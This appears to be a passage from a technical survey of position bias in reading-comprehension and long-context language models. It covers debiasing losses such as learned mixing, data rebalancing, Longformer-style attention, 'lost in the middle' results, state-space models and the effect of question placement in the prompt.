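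Tao and colleagues tested a version of this by training BERT on TriviaQA's Wikipedia documents cut to about 100 words, then testing it on documents of 100 to 800 words. On the validation set, F1 was 72.0 for questions with an answer in the first 100 tokens and 39.0 for the others. Training on documents of 250 and 400 words raised the second score to 45.8 and 49.5. So at least 10 points of the 33-point gap come from the short training texts, and much of the remainder may be due to harder questions.

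Tao and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the good result that Ko and colleagues got by training on passages cut to one sentence. But Ko and colleagues tested their model on paragraphs only about a hundred words longer than its training passages, while Tao and colleagues' model had to handle texts up to eight times as long as those it had trained on.

The best evidence on longer text comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained copies of eight search models on skewed data. The documents had up to 8,192 characters, or roughly 1,400 words, and each copy got about 41,000 questions that were all about the first, middle or last third of a document. All eight models came to favor whichever third their training questions were about. The models that read only from left to right had leaned toward the ends of texts before this training, and the skewed data could reverse that. One of the eight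 has no position encoding, and it also learned the preference.

These models score whole documents instead of selecting answer spans, so the effect may differ in size for reader models. It is probably in the same direction, since a reader model trained on long documents with early answers gets the same kind of signal.

Ko and colleagues expected models that write out their answers to have less position bias than models that predict the answer's position, but left this for later work. Writing out the answer doesn't remove the bias by itself. In 2026 tests, Li and colleagues still found it in language models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, while models that generated a long chain of reasoning before answering did almost equally well wherever the information was.

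## Training methods that remove the position shortcut

When Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on questions answered in the first sentence, its F1 on SQuAD fell to 37.48. A different training method can recover most of that drop. Researchers have either changed the loss function, so that a model gains little by learning where answers usually are, or changed the data, so that answers appear in more varied positions.

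### Product of experts

*Product of experts* trains a reader together with a second model that uses only the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, applied it to several kinds of shortcut, and Ko and colleagues adapted it to answer position. Their second model is the answer prior, a fixed list of how often training answers start at each position. For each training question:

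1. The reader computes its probability $p_i$ for every token $i$, as usual.
2. The program adds the log of the prior, $b_i$, to the log of $p_i$ and applies a softmax.
3. It computes the loss from the combined probability $\hat p_i$ and updates only the reader.

The combined probability is

$$\hat p_i = \text{softmax}(\log p_i + \log b_i) = \frac{p_i\, b_i}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

The program treats end positions in the same way. At test time it drops the prior, and the reader answers from $p_i$ alone.

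Suppose a passage has two sentences, each with one phrase that could be the answer, and 90% of the answers in the training set are in the first sentence. The prior is then 0.9 for the first phrase and 0.1 for the second. The reader model starts with no preference, so it gives each phrase a probability of 0.5.

Without the prior, the average slope of the loss with respect to the first phrase's score is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so training raises that score until the reader's average probability for the phrase reaches 0.9. With the prior, the combined probabilities are already 0.9 and 0.1, so the average slope is 0. Training then favors neither phrase, and the reader can lower the loss further only by using the text.

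Suppose the text of one question points to the second phrase, and the reader model gives the two phrases probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Training multiplies these by the position prior of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives 0.18 and 0.08, or 0.69 and 0.31 after rescaling. At test time there is no prior, so the model returns the second phrase. A model trained without the prior would learn to produce 0.69 and 0.31 itself, and would wrongly return the first phrase.

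### Learned mixing

Clark and colleagues show that multiplying the probabilities is correct if the shortcut's cue and the rest of the input are independent once the answer is known. They say this assumption is often too strong, because the text may indicate when the shortcut will fail.

They built such a case for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They planted one token that usually indicated the right label and a second that showed whether the first was reliable or random. When the first token was random, a reader trained with the plain product assigned that token's label an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased reader would assign it 33%. The reader had learned during training to cancel out the prior on these examples, and kept doing so after the prior was removed.

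*Learned mixing* avoids this by letting the network choose the prior's strength for each example:

$$\hat p_i = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_i + g(X) \log b_i\big)$$

Here $X$ is the network's final vectors. In the version by Ko and colleagues, an extra linear layer turns them into numbers, the function $\ln(1+e^x)$ makes these positive, and the largest becomes $g$. If $g$ is 0, the prior has no effect, and if $g$ is 1, the result is the plain product. The prior of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the first phrase an advantage of 9 to 1 when $g$ is 1, and 81 to 1 when $g$ is 2.

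Learned mixing raised the result on the planted-token test from 22.5% to 34.5%. The factor $g$ was close to 0 when the token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise.

The method can also fail if the network sets $g$ to 0 and learns the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues observed this and added a penalty to the loss that keeps the prior's contribution uneven. Ko and colleagues found that the penalty made little difference for answer position, because $g$ was already large.

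### Results on the skewed SQuAD set

Ko and colleagues tested two priors. The word-level prior gives each word position the share of training answers found there, and the sentence-level prior gives every word in a sentence the share found in that sentence position. They also tested two simpler remedies. The table shows F1 scores for BERT trained on questions whose answers are in the first sentence.

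| Training method | Answer in first sentence | Answer in a later sentence | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 85.81 | 12.12 | 37.48 |
| Entropy regularization | 86.17 | 15.72 | 39.96 |
| Random position indices | 80.73 | 34.63 | 50.49 |
| Word-level prior, product | 87.08 | 12.88 | 38.41 |
| Word-level prior, learned mixing | 86.56 | 13.43 | 38.59 |
| Sentence-level prior, product | 87.06 | 18.73 | 42.24 |
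| Sentence-level prior, learned mixing | 85.15 | 79.79 | 81.64 |

Learned mixing with the sentence-level prior recovered nearly all the accuracy on later answers and lowered accuracy on first-sentence answers by less than a point. Its overall score is still 3.4 points below that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Loose Optimization for Robust Question Answering*, reran the BERT experiment and got similar scores of 40.30 untreated, 43.7 with the product and 81.06 with learned mixing. They also tried a looser loss, which reduces the loss on a batch whenever it is higher than on the previous batch. This raised the learned-mixing score to 81.49, but they trained with a single random seed, so the 0.4-point gain may be noise.

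Other reading models also improved, but they lost more on first-sentence answers. XLNet's score rose from 45.27 untreated to 56.43 with the product and 79.16 with learned mixing. BiDAF's rose from 27.92 to 28.36 and 62.84, respectively. With learned mixing, both models lost 5 to 6 points on first-sentence answers.

The random position indices method replaces BERT's consecutive position numbers with 384 numbers drawn from the range 1 to 512 and sorted, so the same word can get a different number each time. Because the numbers are sorted, the 20th token still gets 27 on average and the 100th gets 133. Early tokens keep low numbers, which probably explains why the method only partly helps. Entropy regularization, a training term that keeps word information evenly spread across positions, hardly helped.

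### Why the plain product recovers so little

The gap between 42.24 and 81.64 probably comes from the size of the bias term. This is an inference from the formulas and the reported value of $g$. Ko and colleagues say only that the value shows a need to balance the two probabilities.

The method is supposed to add the log of the prior to the log probability, but the definition uses the prior itself, which is the share of training answers in each sentence. When all training answers are in the first sentence, the added term is 1 for words in that sentence and 0 for all others, whereas the true logs would be 0 and minus infinity. A first-sentence word is therefore favored over a later word by a factor of only $e^1$, or about 2.7.

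With learned mixing, $g$ averaged 7.42 during BERT's training. The advantage becomes $e^{7.42}$, or about 1,700.

In a passage of five equally long sentences, learning the shortcut lowers the start loss by 1.61 for a reader that begins with no preference. With the plain product, the prior raises the first sentence's combined probability from 20% to 40%, and learning the shortcut can still lower the loss by 0.90. With a factor of 7.42, the combined probability is already 99.8%, and learning the shortcut can lower the loss by only 0.002.

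The word-level results fit this account because each word position has only a small share of the answers, so the added term is close to 0 everywhere and the prior has almost no effect. The account also explains why $g$ grew so large. On this training set, the slope of the loss with respect to $g$ equals the first sentence's combined probability minus 1. This is never positive, so every training step increases $g$ or leaves it unchanged.

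A factor of 1,700 nearly removes the later words from the softmax. Training then resembles the control in which Ko and colleagues cut each passage to its first sentence, except that the model still receives the rest of the text. BERT scores similarly in the two cases, at 81.64 and 81.18. Ko and colleagues don't report results for a plain product with a fixed factor of about 7, which would test the explanation directly.

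### Other positions, other datasets and ordinary training

Ko and colleagues repeated the experiment with other skewed sets and with the full training sets. The table gives BERT's F1 on each dataset's full development set.

| Training questions | Untreated | Learned mixing |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, all | 88.63 | 88.44 |
| SQuAD, answers in second sentence | 43.14 | 80.36 |
| SQuAD, answers in third sentence | 52.89 | 77.91 |
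| SQuAD, answers in fourth sentence | 58.01 | 73.72 |
| SQuAD, answers in fifth sentence or later | 66.69 | 72.30 |
| NewsQA, all | 69.94 | 69.42 |
| NewsQA, answers in first sentence | 27.99 | 44.50 |
| NewsQA, later answers | 56.15 | 58.22 |
| Natural Questions, all | 78.79 | 79.04 |
| Natural Questions, answers in first sentence | 56.79 | 72.83 |
| Natural Questions, later answers | 49.59 | 60.63 |

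On the full training sets, learned mixing changed the score by half a point or less. SQuAD had no position gap to close. The plain product was just as harmless and changed the skewed NewsQA scores by less than a point.

The method helps less when the training answers come from later sentences, probably because the prior is flatter there and the training sets are smaller.

On NewsQA's first-sentence set, learned mixing recovered only 16.5 of the 42 points lost. This may be because questions about the opening of a news story differ in kind from questions about the rest, as the split by question type suggested. A corrected loss can reduce a model's reliance on position, but it can't make up for questions missing from the training set.

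### A bias model that needs no known prior

The answer prior for absolute position is easy to compute by counting. Relative position is the distance from the answer to the nearest word that also occurs in the question. Shinoda and colleagues first had to write a separate rule for relative position in each skewed training set. They then replaced the rules with a *position-only model*, a version of BERT that receives a 1 for every word of the text that also occurs in the question and a 0 for every other word. It can learn any pattern of relative positions in the training data, but nothing about the meaning of the text. The reading-comprehension model then trains with the position-only model's output in place of the prior.

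The table gives the change in F1 from learned mixing, compared with ordinary BERT, for each of the four skewed training sets. *Seen* columns average over the ranges of relative position $d$ that occur in the training set, and *unseen* columns average over the others, weighting each range equally.

| Training questions | Rule-based prior: seen | Rule-based prior: unseen | Position-only model: seen | Position-only model: unseen |
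|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d \le -1$ | +0.8 | +1.4 | −1.6 | +7.4 |
| $d = -1$ or $1$ | −0.2 | +5.9 | −1.9 | +4.7 |
| $d = 0$ | +0.2 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +2.9 |
| $d \ge 1$ | +0.6 | +2.9 | −3.0 | +5.7 |

The position-only model usually gained more on unseen positions but always lost a little on seen ones. Shinoda and colleagues leave this trade-off as an open problem. The gain matters more when the documents in use don't resemble the training set.

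The rule-based prior may look worse here than it should. As printed, its formula for answers that come after a shared word favors words that come before one, and the reverse is true of the formula for answers that come before. If the code followed the formulas, training would have taught the reader to avoid the positions it had never seen. The drop in F1 at $d = 1$ from 71.6 to 25.2, for the reader trained on $d \le -1$ with the plain product, is consistent with this. In the set with $d = -1$ or $1$, where the rule is symmetrical and a reversal can't matter, the rule-based prior did better than the position-only model on both seen and unseen positions.

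On the full SQuAD training set, learned mixing with the position-only model stayed within 1.2 points of ordinary BERT at every relative position, while the plain product lost up to 5 points.

### Rebalancing the training data

Developers can also change the mix of training questions without changing the loss. On SQuAD, a mix with about 70% of the answers outside the first sentence closes the position gap. Shinoda and colleagues found the position shortcut easier to fix this way than the others they tested. For word matching and type matching, a gap remained at almost every proportion, and they conclude that fixing those shortcuts also requires changing the training method.

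Rebalancing shrinks the training set if the developer drops the surplus examples. Yu and colleagues started with 481,236 verified questions for their search models and kept 40,935, or 8.5%, in the balanced set. Some of this loss came from matching the length groups and the size of the skewed sets. Balancing position alone within each length group would have left up to 188,712 questions, or 39%.

Training on the balanced data reduced position sensitivity by 56% to 87% on tests that vary where the evidence appears. On the SQuAD-based test, all eight models also scored higher on average than the copies trained on document openings. BERT's nDCG@10 rose from 0.438 to 0.487.

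Resampling, which repeats the rare examples, avoids discarding any. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) compared it with learned mixing and with a method that lowers the model's confidence on examples a shortcut can solve. They trained BERT on SQuAD and measured each method's effect on six shortcuts. Only resampling reduced the model's reliance on all six. Learned mixing reduced reliance most on average, but it lowered F1 on three other question-answering datasets by an average of 5.3 points, compared with 0.5 for resampling. It also needed 60,000 to 100,000 training steps, while resampling converged within 10,000.

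These results are a reason for caution about learned mixing in general, but the six shortcuts don't include answer position. Mikula and colleagues also used a different kind of bias model from Ko and colleagues, who used a simple list of shares and report training times close to normal. Mikula and colleagues used a BERT trained from scratch. It often gave probabilities near 1, so they had to rescale its output, and the best scale differed between shortcuts.

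Rebalancing also needs some examples that the shortcut can't solve, so if every answer in the training set is in the first sentence, there is nothing to repeat. Reweighting, which gives an example less weight the better the shortcut predicts its answer, has the same limit. Clark and colleagues found that it did poorly when the shortcut worked about equally well on almost every example, because the weights were then nearly the same.

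### Moving the answers

Shuffling the sentences of each passage creates late answers where there were none. In the first-sentence experiment, it matched learned mixing for BERT and beat it by 7.0 points for XLNet and 2.4 for BiDAF. But shuffling also destroys the order of the text, so "he" may come before the name it refers to. This problem is hard to see on SQuAD because most of its questions need only one sentence.

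Disrupting a document's order can hurt performance on tasks that need more of the document. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) trained language models to write summaries and cite the passages behind them. Training on documents in their normal order led the models to extract more passages but did little to even out where those passages came from. Training on shuffled documents could reduce the position bias, but it lowered the quality of the citations and evidence. The cut and swap that Hofstätter and colleagues used disrupts the text less, since it breaks only one sentence per passage and keeps the rest in order.

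Evidence has to be shuffled during training to remove the position shortcut. Shuffling it only at test time changes which text is in the favored position, but doesn't remove the model's bias toward that position. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) shuffled the evidence only at test time and estimated how much each piece contributed to the answer. When four pieces of evidence used an ambiguous term differently, the first piece contributed 59% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 25% if all four had contributed equally.

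Developers can also hide a short piece of evidence at a random depth in a long document. This trains the model on answer positions that short texts never reach, and it lets the tester control exactly how those positions are distributed. But the evidence is then unrelated to the text around it, so the model may learn to spot the passage that doesn't belong. That would explain why retraining Laya in this way helped only with some kinds of filler.

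*LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) builds training examples in which the text surrounding the evidence is also relevant. A language model extracts passages from across a long document, or from several related ones, and links those that depend on each other. It then writes a question that needs the linked passages and an answer that quotes each in turn. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, found evidence reliably at different positions after training on 2,000 such examples. On three tests of long-document understanding, the Qwen2.5-7B version averaged 45.2%, compared with 39.4% for the best of four earlier datasets cut to the same size. The method also changes the task types, difficulty and answer format, so the even performance across positions may not be due to where the evidence was placed.

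### Models that write out their answers

A model that generates text has no start and end positions, so a developer can't simply add an answer prior to its output. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Position Debiasing for Large Language Models*, use the model's own answers from before fine-tuning instead, on the grounds that a pretrained model depends less on position. The program discards answers that differ too much from the correct one, then trains on a weighted sum of two losses:

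$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{correct}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{own}}$$

Here $L_{\text{correct}}$ is the loss on the correct answers, $L_{\text{own}}$ is the loss on the model's own earlier answers, and $\alpha$ is 0.1 or 0.2. This method does not require anyone to identify the bias in advance.

Flan-T5 was tested on two sets of conversational questions. Position here means the distance between the text that supports the previous answer and the text that supports the current one. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the reference answer.

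| Method | CoQAR: familiar positions | CoQAR: other positions | CANARD: familiar positions | CANARD: other positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.4 | 39.8 | 34.0 | 17.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.6 | 51.9 | 67.5 | 20.8 |
| Random position indices | 61.5 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 20.4 |
| Training on own answers as well | 66.3 | 53.7 | 65.7 | 21.9 |

The method gained 1 to 2 points on unfamiliar positions. On CANARD, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 33.5 points at familiar positions and by 3.5 at unfamiliar ones, so nearly all of that gap remains. The two groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from harder questions at the unfamiliar positions.

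## Models that read the whole document in one pass

Truncation, sliding windows and passage selection exist because readers such as BERT can process only 512 tokens at a time. Since 2020, researchers have built models that accept thousands of tokens, and some newer ones accept hundreds of thousands. These models can read a whole article at once, so the system has no window scores to compare. Their accuracy may still depend on where in the text the answer is.

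### Encoders with local and global attention

BERT compares every token with every other, which takes too much computation for long texts. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) replaces most of these comparisons with *local attention*, in which each token attends only to a window of tokens around it, half on each side. With a window of 512 tokens, an input of 4,096 tokens needs about 2.1 million comparisons instead of 16.8 million. For a fixed window size, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the input's length rather than its square.

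Stacking layers lets information travel further than one window. In each layer, a token draws on neighbors up to 256 tokens away, which have already drawn on their own neighbors in the layer below. After 12 layers, information can travel 12 × 256 = 3,072 tokens. If the question is at the start of the input, a token at position 4,000 would receive nothing from it, and the model would have to score a late answer without any information from the question.

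Longformer avoids this with *global attention*, in which a few chosen tokens attend to the whole input and every other token attends to them. For question answering, Beltagy and colleagues choose the tokens of the question. A 14-token question adds only about 115,000 comparisons, and global attention links it to every position in a single layer. Beltagy and colleagues started from RoBERTa's weights and continued pretraining on longer text, up to 4,096 tokens. *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar design that also connects each token to a few random others.

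Giving the question global attention, which links it to every part of the text, matters more than lengthening the input. *The NLP Task Effectiveness of Long-Range Transformers* (Qin, Feng and Van Durme, 2022) reports tests of Longformer and BigBird on TriviaQA. With local attention only, Longformer reached an F1 of 63.9% when it read the text in separate 512-token pieces and 63.7% when it read the input whole. Adding global attention on the question raised the whole-input score to 73.0%. BigBird rose from 63.5% with 512-token pieces to 71.8% with the whole input and global attention on the question.

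Researchers usually report one overall score for extractive readers of this type and rarely publish accuracy by answer position. Qin and colleagues split their TriviaQA scores by document length and found that global attention had a larger advantage on longer documents. That doesn't tell us whether accuracy is lower for late answers than for early ones in the same document.

Two results suggest that an encoder can read distant text without using it well. In a task that links mentions of the same person or thing, Qin and colleagues found that a longer input didn't help Longformer with mentions that were far apart, and that it lost more accuracy with distance than models that read shorter pieces. Laya, the multiple-choice encoder that Khan and T tested, did worse when the evidence was in the middle of a text than when it was at the start, even when it could read the whole text.

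### What longer input buys

Hudson and Al Moubayed (2022) built *MuLD*, a benchmark of six tasks in which every document has more than 10,000 tokens. They compared Longformer with T5, a model that generates its answers and reads at most 512 tokens.

| Task | Measure | T5 | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about novels and film scripts | ROUGE-L | 19.0 | 22.1 |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia articles | ROUGE-L | 27.6 | 30.5 |
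| Deciding whether a film character is a hero or a villain | F1 | 54.0 | 82.6 |
| Translating subtitles | ROUGE-L | 35.4 | 22.2 |

Longformer scored about 3 points higher than T5 on question answering, but neither model read a whole document. Hudson and Al Moubayed split each document into 200-token chunks, scored the chunks by word overlap with the question, and passed on the ten best. Those ten chunks make up roughly 2% of the text of the novels and scripts, which average about 89,000 tokens in the test set. T5 had room for about a quarter of the selected chunks and Longformer had room for all of them, so the gain reflects an input of 2,000 selected tokens instead of 500.

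The large gain on film characters comes from a test set of only 86 scripts, and the models there also read selected passages, such as those around a character's first and last mention. T5 did better than Longformer on subtitles, and Hudson and Al Moubayed suggest that Longformer did worse because it had to write much longer outputs.

MuLD does not include scores by answer position, though its Wikipedia questions would suit such a test. Each document for those questions is a shuffled series of articles, so the supporting text can appear anywhere.

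### Lost in the middle

Generative language models read a prompt from left to right and write the answer one token at a time. Liu and colleagues ran their relocation test with 10, 20 or 30 passages and counted a response as correct if it contained one of the reference answers. The table shows accuracy by the position of the answer passage in the 20-passage test, which had about 3,000 tokens in total.

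| Place of the answer passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 | MPT-30B-Instruct | LongChat-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% | 53.7% | 68.6% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% | 52.2% | 55.3% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% | 52.7% | 52.5% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% | 56.3% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the passage containing the answer moved from first to tenth place, which left it below the 56.1% the model scored with no passages. The drop from the first place to the worst was 15.6 points with 10 passages, and 22.9 points with 30 passages for the version with a longer input limit.

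These models do poorly when the answer is in the middle, whereas a model that truncates a long document does worst when the answer is at the end. Three of the four models scored clearly higher with the answer in last place than in tenth. The exception, LongChat, scored 55.0% with the answer last, slightly below its score at the tenth place and 13.6 points below its score at the first. GPT-3.5-Turbo came close to the same pattern with 10 passages, scoring 61.2% with the answer fifth and 62.4% with it last.

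Claude-1.3 and MPT lost only 4 or 5 points between the best and worst answer positions, so even in 2023 the dip was small in some models. GPT-4 scored higher than all the other models on a sample of 500 questions, but its accuracy curve had the same shape.

Liu and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the dip. It remained when they shuffled the distractors and told the model they had, so models weren't just trusting the order of search results. It also remained with random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although accuracy was higher. GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token limit had almost the same curve as the 4,000-token version, so the higher limit didn't improve the use of text that fit within the lower one.

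Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, didn't cause the dip in accuracy. MPT-30B had a gap of nearly 10 points between its best and worst answer positions before this training and about 4 points after it. Model size did affect which positions worked best. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 was more accurate only when the answer was near the end, while the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions were more accurate when it was near either end.

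Flan-UL2's encoder reads its input in both directions, as BERT does. On inputs no longer than the 2,048 tokens of its training sequences, the model's accuracy differed by 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst answer positions. On longer inputs, Flan-UL2 too was less accurate when the answer was in the middle.

### Answers at 10,000-token steps

The passages in those tests would fill about a dozen pages at most. *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?* tested inputs of up to 80,000 tokens and moved the answer passage in steps of 10,000. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's scores at the longest length, with 50 questions from each dataset. The PubMed questions are about medical abstracts from 2024, which the model can't have seen in training.

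| Answer at token | Natural Questions | SQuAD | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 68 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 26 | 76 |
| 20,000 | 38 | 60 | 46 |
| 30,000 | 42 | 74 | 52 |
| 40,000 | 46 | 70 | 52 |
| 50,000 | 48 | 88 | 56 |
| 60,000 | 48 | 84 | 60 |
| 70,000 | 52 | 88 | 58 |
| 80,000 | 74 | 90 | 94 |

Scores are lowest when the answer is 10,000 or 20,000 tokens into the document, rather than at the exact middle, and mostly rise from there toward the end. In all three datasets, scores were higher with the answer at token 70,000 than at token 20,000. With 50 questions per cell, a difference of a few points is not meaningful, but the lowest score in each column is 38 to 64 points below the highest.

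On Natural Questions, the distractors probably cause part of the early weakness, because the test put the most relevant ones first and those were the most likely to mislead the model. This doesn't explain the low score at token 10,000 on SQuAD, where the distractors came from unrelated articles.

*Evaluating Language Model Context Windows* (2024) filled each model's context window, moved the answer document through it, and found that most models were weakest when the document was between 25% and 75% of the way through. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) used questions that the models could answer only with the right Wikipedia page in the input. The dip in the middle was clearest in shorter inputs. In longer ones, accuracy was lower the earlier the page came, which resembles GPT-4 Turbo's scores after the first 10,000 tokens.

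### Transformers and state-space models

If attention causes the preference for openings, a model without attention shouldn't have it, so state-space models are the obvious test. A state-space model reads one token at a time and uses each to update a fixed-size summary called its state. When it reaches the question, it can't reread earlier passages and has only what the state has kept.

In October 2026, Behera and colleagues compared a Transformer with two state-space models, Mamba and Mamba-2, on Liu and colleagues' test with 10 passages. All three models have 2.7 to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on the same dataset. The table gives differences in accuracy, where 0.01 is one percentage point, with 95% intervals in brackets.

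| Model | Primacy (start minus middle) | Recency (end minus middle) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia) | +0.052 (0.032 to 0.072) | +0.075 (0.054 to 0.097) |
| Mamba | −0.001 (−0.016 to 0.014) | +0.077 (0.058 to 0.097) |
| Mamba-2 | −0.018 (−0.034 to −0.003) | +0.105 (0.086 to 0.124) |

All three did better when the answer came at the end than in the middle, but only the Transformer also did better when it came at the start. A single comparison could reflect the particular models chosen, so Behera and colleagues compared five pairs, each a Transformer and a state-space model of similar size. In the three larger pairs, the Transformer's primacy was 5 to 7 points higher. In the two smallest pairs there was no difference, but those models could barely answer the questions.

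The models in a pair also differ in ways other than attention, such as depth and position encoding. A closer comparison used two 8-billion-parameter models with the same training data, one a pure state-space model and the other a hybrid with some attention layers. Primacy was +0.008 in the pure model and +0.027 in the hybrid, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.006 to 0.044. The difference is in the same direction, but it doesn't settle whether attention is the cause.

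Behera and colleagues also found that the Transformers with more attention concentrated on the first few tokens of the input showed greater primacy. Larger models had more of both, so the correlation may not be causal.

### Why it matters where the question goes

A generative model computes each token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. If the question comes after the documents, the passages' vectors can't depend on it. A passage on Wilhelm Röntgen gets the same vectors whether the question is about the first Nobel Prize in physics or about his birthplace. If the question comes first, the passages' vectors can reflect whether they are relevant, but the question's vectors contain no information from the documents.

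The order of the question and documents should matter even more to a state-space model, because its state has to keep or discard information as the model reads. Behera and colleagues tested this on 200 questions. With the question only after the documents, the state-space model had a primacy of 0.000 and a recency of +0.070. With the question only before them, primacy was +0.020 and recency fell to +0.010. With the question in both places, primacy rose to +0.103, probably because the model could recognize the answer in the first passage and keep it.

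A flat curve isn't necessarily good, since a model that ignored the documents would also have one. The Transformer's preference for openings also depended on the prompt, and a different template cut its primacy from +0.070 to +0.005. Differences between prompts can therefore be as large as the difference between a Transformer and a state-space model, and it is easy to mistake one effect for the other when testing with only one prompt.

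Putting the question both before and after the text doesn't help with every task. It helped GPT-3.5-Turbo when Liu and colleagues asked models to look up a value in a list of 300 random key-value pairs. With the question only at the end, the model scored as low as 45.6%, depending on the value's position, and with the question at both ends it scored 100% at every position. But in the test with 20 passages, the same change slightly raised accuracy for answers at the very start and slightly lowered it elsewhere.

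Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 generative models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about passages from four datasets. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which was almost the same as their accuracy with no passage.

The proposed explanation is the causal mask. If the passage comes last, the model computes the vectors for the four options without information from the passage. It then has to compare the options with the evidence in a single step, when it produces its answer. Encoders such as BERT, which read in both directions, had a gap of only 0.02 points between the two orders.

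Three further tests support this explanation:

- Ok and Lee put the passage first but blocked attention from the options to the passage. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- They put the passage last and repeated the options after it. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8%.
- They asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which gives them more tokens that can attend to both the passage and the options. The gap between the two orders fell from 14.7 points to 7.5.

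Unfamiliarity with the unusual order doesn't seem to explain the gap. If it did, instruction-tuned models, which see many prompts with the passage first, should have a larger gap than the base models they came from, but the gaps were nearly identical. Five worked examples in the unusual order added only 3.1 points.

The gap was 6 to 7 points for passages of about 70 tokens and 21 to 25 points for passages of 200 to 300 tokens. Placing the question first may do less harm with open questions than in these tests, because the model has no options to compare.

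In a long document, an early or late passage can be tens of thousands of tokens away from the question. *Can't Remember Details in Long Documents?* repeats the question every 10,000 tokens. At 80,000 tokens, this raised GPT-4 Turbo's average score from 48.9 to 58.0 on Natural Questions and from 66.0 to 77.1 on PubMed, but lowered it from 72.0 to 70.4 on SQuAD. Putting all the copies at the beginning did much less. In SQuAD documents of 40,000 tokens, the score was 70.0 with no copies, 70.4 with all of them at the beginning and 88.0 with them spread out. The benefit apparently comes from having a copy of the question near the evidence.

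The test slightly favors the method because the answers were always placed at multiples of 10,000 tokens, where the reminders were. With a reminder every 20,000 tokens, the SQuAD score was 84.4, still well above the score without reminders.

Splitting the task into two steps worked better still. GPT-4 Turbo first named up to five passages that seemed most relevant, with reminders in the text, and then answered from those passages alone, so the second reading was short. For PubMed answers at token 40,000 of an 80,000-token document, the score rose from 52 to 94.

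### Position inside the layers

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributes to next-word prediction at each layer of four generative Transformers, from GPT-2 to Llama-3-8B. They slid a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so every word appeared once at each of the ten positions. This removes the effect of which words tend to come first or last.

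If all places counted equally, the last two would contribute 20% of the total. In early layers they contributed 30% to 40%, and their share grew with every layer until the final one relied almost entirely on the last word. The first two places had a smaller advantage, which peaked in the early layers and then shrank. Rahimi and colleagues found almost the same profiles after scrambling the words (correlation above 0.99), so the profiles come from the model and not from the text. With 50-word windows, the middle contributed less than either end.

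These results can be reconciled with the proof by Wu and colleagues that a causal mask favors early tokens more with every layer. Wu and colleagues tracked how much of each token's content ends up in the later vectors, while Rahimi and colleagues measured which vectors the prediction depends on. A vector near the end can already contain much of what came before it. The final layer's concentration on the last word is built in, because the model predicts the next word from the last word's vector.

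The preference for the end is consistent with the recency effect that Behera and colleagues found in every model. But predicting the next word after ten or fifty words is a different task from finding a fact in thousands of tokens, so the layer profiles can only suggest a cause for the question-answering curves.

### Small gaps in large models

In October 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the 20-passage test on models ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They placed the answer passage 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The table shows how many points each model's exact-match score differs between its best and worst positions. The average covers English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish.

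| Model | English | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

The gap was 22 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023 and is 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, or about ten questions in 500. Most of the curves are still lowest in the middle, but the dip is now shallow.

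Model size explains only part of this. Most of the improvement in the table comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V4 has the same average gap as Qwen3-8B, a model hundreds of times smaller. DeepSeek-V4 did worst in Arabic, with a gap of 6.2 points, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.2.

Li and colleagues also ran the two DeepSeek models in a mode that writes out a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and accuracy was then more even across positions. To find out why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In about 25, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile contradictory passages. In about 18, it had cited passages but missed the most relevant one. For the other 22, the reason was unclear. Reasoning therefore seems to help by making the model compare passages before it answers, but it also takes much more computation.

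### What a 20-passage test leaves out

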